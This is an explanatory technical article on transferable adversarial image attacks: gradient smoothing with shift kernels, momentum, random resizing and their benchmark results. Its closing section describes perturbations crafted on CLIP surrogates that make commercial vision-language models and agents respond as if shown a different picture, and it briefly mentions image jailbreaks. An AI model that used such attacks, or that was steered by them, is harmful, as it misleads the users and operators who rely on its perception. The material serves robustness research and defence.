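A changed answer isn't always a new error, because the first answer may have been wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions about only 560 pictures, and newer models have replaced both, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

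Shifting an image often barely changes average performance. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to label each pixel of a picture. A cyclic shift lowered the mean overlap between predicted and true regions only from 0.762 to 0.760. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, averaged a model's predictions over four positions of the patch grid. On street scenes, this raised the overlap score from 52.90 to 53.53 out of 100 but made the model about four times slower. Averaging over whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22, so about half of the small gain may not need special treatment of the patches.

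These averages are compatible with the larger worst-case losses. A random shift left the ordinary XCiT-Small's predicted label unchanged for 91.4% of pictures, but an attacker who could choose among 169 shifts lowered its accuracy by 11 points. Finding the harmful shift took at most 169 forward passes and no gradient.

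## Averaging gradients over shifted images to fool models the attacker cannot see

An attacker who cannot see the target model's weights can craft a perturbation on a surrogate model, and it may also fool the target. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over shifted copies of the image is one way to make this more likely, even when the attacker does not shift the final image.

### When a perturbation transfers

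Let g be the surrogate's input gradient and h the target's. The attacker knows only g, so the FGSM step is δ = ε · sign(g). To first order, it changes the target's loss by

h · δ = ε · Σᵢ hᵢ sign(gᵢ)

Changing a pixel helps the attack if g and h have the same sign there and hurts it otherwise. Suppose all the target's derivatives have the same magnitude and the signs agree at 60% of the pixels. The step then achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the first-order increase available to an attacker who knows h. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 78 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

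Taking more steps on the surrogate can make transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with ε = 16/255 and a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of pictures and the basic iterative method on 99.6%, but on 12 other models FGSM succeeded 28.7% of the time on average and the iterative method 21.7%. The extra steps follow curves in the surrogate's loss that the other models don't share.

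Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compare a perturbation that fools only the surrogate model to a model that overfits its training data. The attacker fits the perturbation to the surrogate but needs it to work on the target. Training on altered copies of the data helps a model generalise, so computing gradients on altered copies of the image might help a perturbation transfer to the target.

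### From 225 gradients to one

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, look for one perturbation that raises the loss on many shifted copies of the picture at once. They maximise

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ L(Tᵢⱼ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Tᵢⱼ shifts a picture by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that copy. Both offsets run from −k to k, which gives (2k + 1)² copies, or 225 for k = 7. Computing a gradient for each copy would take 225 backward passes per step. Dong and colleagues reduce this to one:

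1. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(Tᵢⱼ(x)) with respect to x is the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same offset: T₋ᵢ₋ⱼ(∇L(Tᵢⱼ(x))).
2. They assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted picture is about the same as at the original: ∇L(Tᵢⱼ(x)) ≈ ∇L(x).
3. The weighted sum then becomes Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ T₋ᵢ₋ⱼ(∇L(x)), which adds up shifted copies of a single gradient. This is a convolution, W ∗ ∇L(x), where the kernel W is a small grid with entries Wᵢⱼ = w₋ᵢ₋ⱼ.

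The one-step version of the attack is x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇L(x)). The multi-step version applies the kernel W to the gradient at every step. The attacker submits the perturbed image without shifting it.

### How smoothing changes the sign step

In one dimension, the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) replaces each derivative with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The table applies it to a row of five pixels, with derivatives beyond the ends set to zero.

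| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Sign step | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
| Sign step after smoothing | +ε | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |

Smoothing changes the gradient at pixel 2 from −0.2 to ¼ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.2) + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.15, because the gradients at both neighbours are positive. This sign change lowers the first-order gain on the surrogate from 2.4ε to 2.0ε. If the target's gradient is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, −0.5, −0.3), the gain on the target rises from 1.0ε to 1.6ε. But if the target's derivative at pixel 2 is −0.3 instead, the gain falls from 1.6ε to 1.0ε. Smoothing helps only when the fine detail in the surrogate's gradient is mostly specific to the surrogate.

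This kernel keeps 85% of the amplitude of gradient waves 8 pixels long, 50% at 4 pixels and none at 2. Larger kernels also remove coarser detail. Dong and colleagues compared three kernel shapes in attacks on the network Inception v3. Their strongest attack averaged a 29.8% success rate against eight defences with an equal-weight kernel and 41.1% with a Gaussian kernel, which gives larger shifts less weight. The success rate rose with kernel size up to about 15 × 15 and then levelled off.

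### Does the gradient stay the same when the picture moves?

Dong and colleagues justify step 2 by assuming that convolutional networks are nearly invariant to shifts of up to 10 pixels. To check this, they shifted 1,000 pictures by up to 10 pixels in each direction, ran them through four networks and plotted the average loss at each offset. The loss surfaces were generally smooth.

That check is compatible with the shift sensitivity described in the previous section, because the average loss can stay level while the loss on individual images jumps. The check also measures the loss, whereas step 2 is about the gradient.

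Step 2 would be false even with perfect shift invariance. If shifting the picture doesn't change the loss, the gradient shifts with the picture. For example, the sum of the squared pixel values stays the same under a shift if nothing leaves the frame. With that sum as the loss, the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) has the gradient (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). Shifting the row one pixel to the right gives the gradient (0, 0, 0, 2, 0), and shifting that gradient back gives (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). The true average over shifts is therefore the original gradient, while the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) turns it into (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0).

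Step 2 instead requires the gradient to stay in place when the image shifts. The kernel can still be useful, but a better explanation for its success may be that it produces smooth perturbations.

### The test on eight defences

Dong and colleagues attacked three networks trained on adversarial examples, the top three entries in a 2017 defence competition, and two defences that process the image before classifying it, one of them by JPEG compression. They used only undefended networks as surrogates, set ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives the average success rate over the eight defences.

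| Attack | One surrogate (Inception v3) | With kernel | Four surrogates | With kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| Momentum | 14.5% | 29.5% | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| Random resizing | 19.7% | 41.1% | 61.9% | 82.0% |

The kernel roughly doubled the success rate with one surrogate. Using four surrogates doubled the best attack's success again, from 41.1% to 82.0%, so they contributed as much as the kernel did. A perturbation that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Dong and colleagues concluded that the defences of the time were far from secure.

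The 82% is a dated result, obtained against defences from 2017 and 2018 with only convolutional surrogates and a budget twice the 8/255 now common on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues attribute the kernel's success to defended networks basing their predictions on different image regions than ordinary networks do. For some of the defences, a simpler explanation is that the kernel smooths the perturbation, and a denoiser removes coarse patterns less easily than fine ones.

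### Momentum, random resizing, rotation and scale

Momentum steadies the gradient over the course of the attack. At each step, the attacker adds the new gradient, scaled to an ℓ1 norm of 1, to a running total m, and steps along the sign of that total:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁ and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁)

With μ = 1, as in the tests by Dong and colleagues, all earlier gradients count equally. Suppose one pixel's scaled derivatives over four steps are proportional to 3, −1, 2 and −1. Ordinary sign steps would move the pixel up, down, up and down, returning it to its starting value. Momentum uses the sign of the running total instead. The totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel moves up every time.

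The second method, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), often resizes the picture by a random amount and pads it back to its original size at a random position before computing a gradient. The steps therefore use gradients of slightly different pictures, and the padding also shifts the content. Attacks that combined this method with momentum transferred better than attacks that used either alone.

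Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) extend the kernel to rotation and scale in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*. They convert the gradient to polar coordinates, where each point has an angle and a distance from the centre. Rotating a picture then shifts it along the angle axis, which a kernel can handle as before. Scaling is only approximately a shift along the distance axis, because when a picture grows by 5%, a point 20 pixels from the centre moves outwards by 1 pixel and a point 100 pixels away moves by 5.

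Xiang and colleagues replace the near-invariance assumption with an explicit limit on how fast the gradient can change. This makes the approximation error easier to bound, but the bound may be loose because a small shift can change pixel values a lot. In their tests, the method took about 99% less computation than averaging over sampled transformations. When transferred to six defences, it also had a success rate 7.5% higher than that of the best earlier attack.

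### What controlled comparisons credit to each method

Wang and colleagues ran all their attacks with the same images, budget and number of steps, which makes the methods easier to compare. The table averages their results by type of target. The kernel and random resizing were both added to momentum.

| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
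| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Momentum and kernel | 47.9% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |

Random resizing helped against every type of target, while the kernel helped only against the defences. Most of the kernel's gain came from two defences that remove noise from the image. The kernel raised the attack's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, but by only about one percentage point against an adversarially trained network. This pattern fits the explanation based on smooth perturbations.

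Newer methods do far better. The strongest in this part of the benchmark combines random transformations with random perturbations and averaged 91.2% over all 13 networks, including the surrogate. But some methods compute many gradients per step and others only one, so part of the difference may come from the extra computation.

Zhao and colleagues compared similar attacks using the same number of altered copies for each. With an Inception v3 surrogate, a ResNet-50 target and 20 copies, random resizing succeeded on 76.5% of pictures, and a later method that adds random noise succeeded on 68.6%. Resizing with one copy succeeded on 65.4%, so comparing that result with the later method's 20-copy result makes the later method look better. Resizing came first and shifting second in all their comparisons within this group. They also found that momentum attacks reach their best transfer within about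 ten steps, after which more steps can reduce it.

The good result for shifting seems to conflict with the kernel's poor results on ordinary networks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues compared real altered copies, while the kernel smooths a single gradient. Jiang and Chen (2026) provide evidence in *The Scissors Effect* that the two methods differ. They measured the separate effects of resizing and shifting on the success rate, in percentage points.

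| Surrogate | Resizing | Shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | +4.4 | +8.5 |
| Adversarially trained networks | −9.7 | −2.3 |

Averaging gradients over images that were actually shifted helped with ordinary surrogates and did slight harm with adversarially trained ones. Smoothing the gradient with the kernel did much more harm with adversarially trained surrogates, a loss of 18.4 points.

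Jiang and Chen suggest that averaging helps by removing noise from the gradient. They measured the cosine between the gradients at an image before and after a tiny random change. It was about 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for an adversarially trained one. The trained model's gradient would then have little noise to remove, so the distortion from resizing would do more harm than good. They offer this only as a possible explanation. One surrogate, adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, had gradients noisy enough that resizing should have helped, but resizing made the attack 6.6 points worse. On CIFAR-100, the effect was close to zero.

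The choice of surrogate mattered more than any of these transformations. With momentum alone, images made using an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a Swin transformer 41.2% of the time. Adversarially training the ResNet-50 with a budget of only 0.5/255 raised the rate to 88.4%, but a budget of 8/255 brought it back down to 44.4%. A defender who tests a model against an ordinary surrogate can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

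Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. Jiang and Chen ran a momentum attack from the same surrogate on the same target with two software libraries, which use different step sizes, step counts and preprocessing. The success rate was 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with the other.

Success rates also depend on whether they include pictures that the target gets wrong anyway. One adversarially trained network tested by Zhao and colleagues misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered pictures. Momentum, shifting and resizing each had success rates between 22% and 23%, so they had almost no effect on it. An attack with an adversarially trained surrogate reached 62.0%.

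Most of these tests also give the attacker an advantage. Zhao and colleagues used surrogates and targets trained on the same public dataset, as is usual. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises popular evaluations for assuming knowledge that a true black-box attacker would lack. Zhao and colleagues also tested one commercial system, Google Cloud Vision. Ordinary PGD examples fooled it 55% of the time, momentum examples 61% and random-resizing examples 65%, although its labels differ from those of ImageNet.

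### Transfer to vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Attackers usually use open image encoders such as CLIP as surrogates for these models. CLIP represents images and captions in a shared space, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the similarity between an image and some chosen content instead of the gradient of a classification loss.

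Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used targeted attacks to make models respond as if shown a different picture. They crafted the perturbations using three CLIP surrogates, without querying the models under attack. Their method favours perturbations that work consistently across surrogates and altered views of the picture. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average over ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack and 44.0% for FOA-Attack, two earlier methods, using the same surrogates.

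| Target | M-Attack | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |

Giving the models more reasoning effort did not reliably protect them. The method's own developers produced these results, and the strongest of six earlier methods trailed by only 11.6 points on the commercial models, so the advance is smaller than the table suggests. The 2025 M-Attack paper, which *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites, claimed in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The drop to 36.2% may be due to newer targets, a stricter test or both.

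Using several surrogates also helps. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of AI agents that must respect price limits, perturbations from a single surrogate succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time. Using two surrogates raised this to 41%, and using four raised it to 45%. The attack worked on 82% of pictures against a CLIP encoder, but on only 39% and 45% against two encoders of other types. The paper describes these figures as rounded and the encoder test as preliminary, but they suggest that the attack's success depends partly on similarity to CLIP.

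*ADVEDM* (2025) attacks models that control robots and other embodied agents. It used four encoders as surrogates, 100 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The success rates of its two methods fell by about 20% and 30% when the targets changed from models the attacker partly knew to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful if the similarity between picture and caption, as measured by CLIP, falls below a threshold. Its method's average success rate over many thresholds was 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. Lowering this similarity is easier than making a model describe a chosen scene, so these figures don't show that the attack is nearly as strong as the one by Nie and colleagues.

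*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) measures an attack's success by whether a system still finds a picture's matching text. In one test, its attack pushed the correct text out of first place 57.2% of the time, but out of the top ten only 27.3%.

Transfer is also less reliable for some goals. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on 16 open vision-language models. Text jailbreaks could transfer between models, but earlier research on the same family of models had found that image jailbreaks did not.
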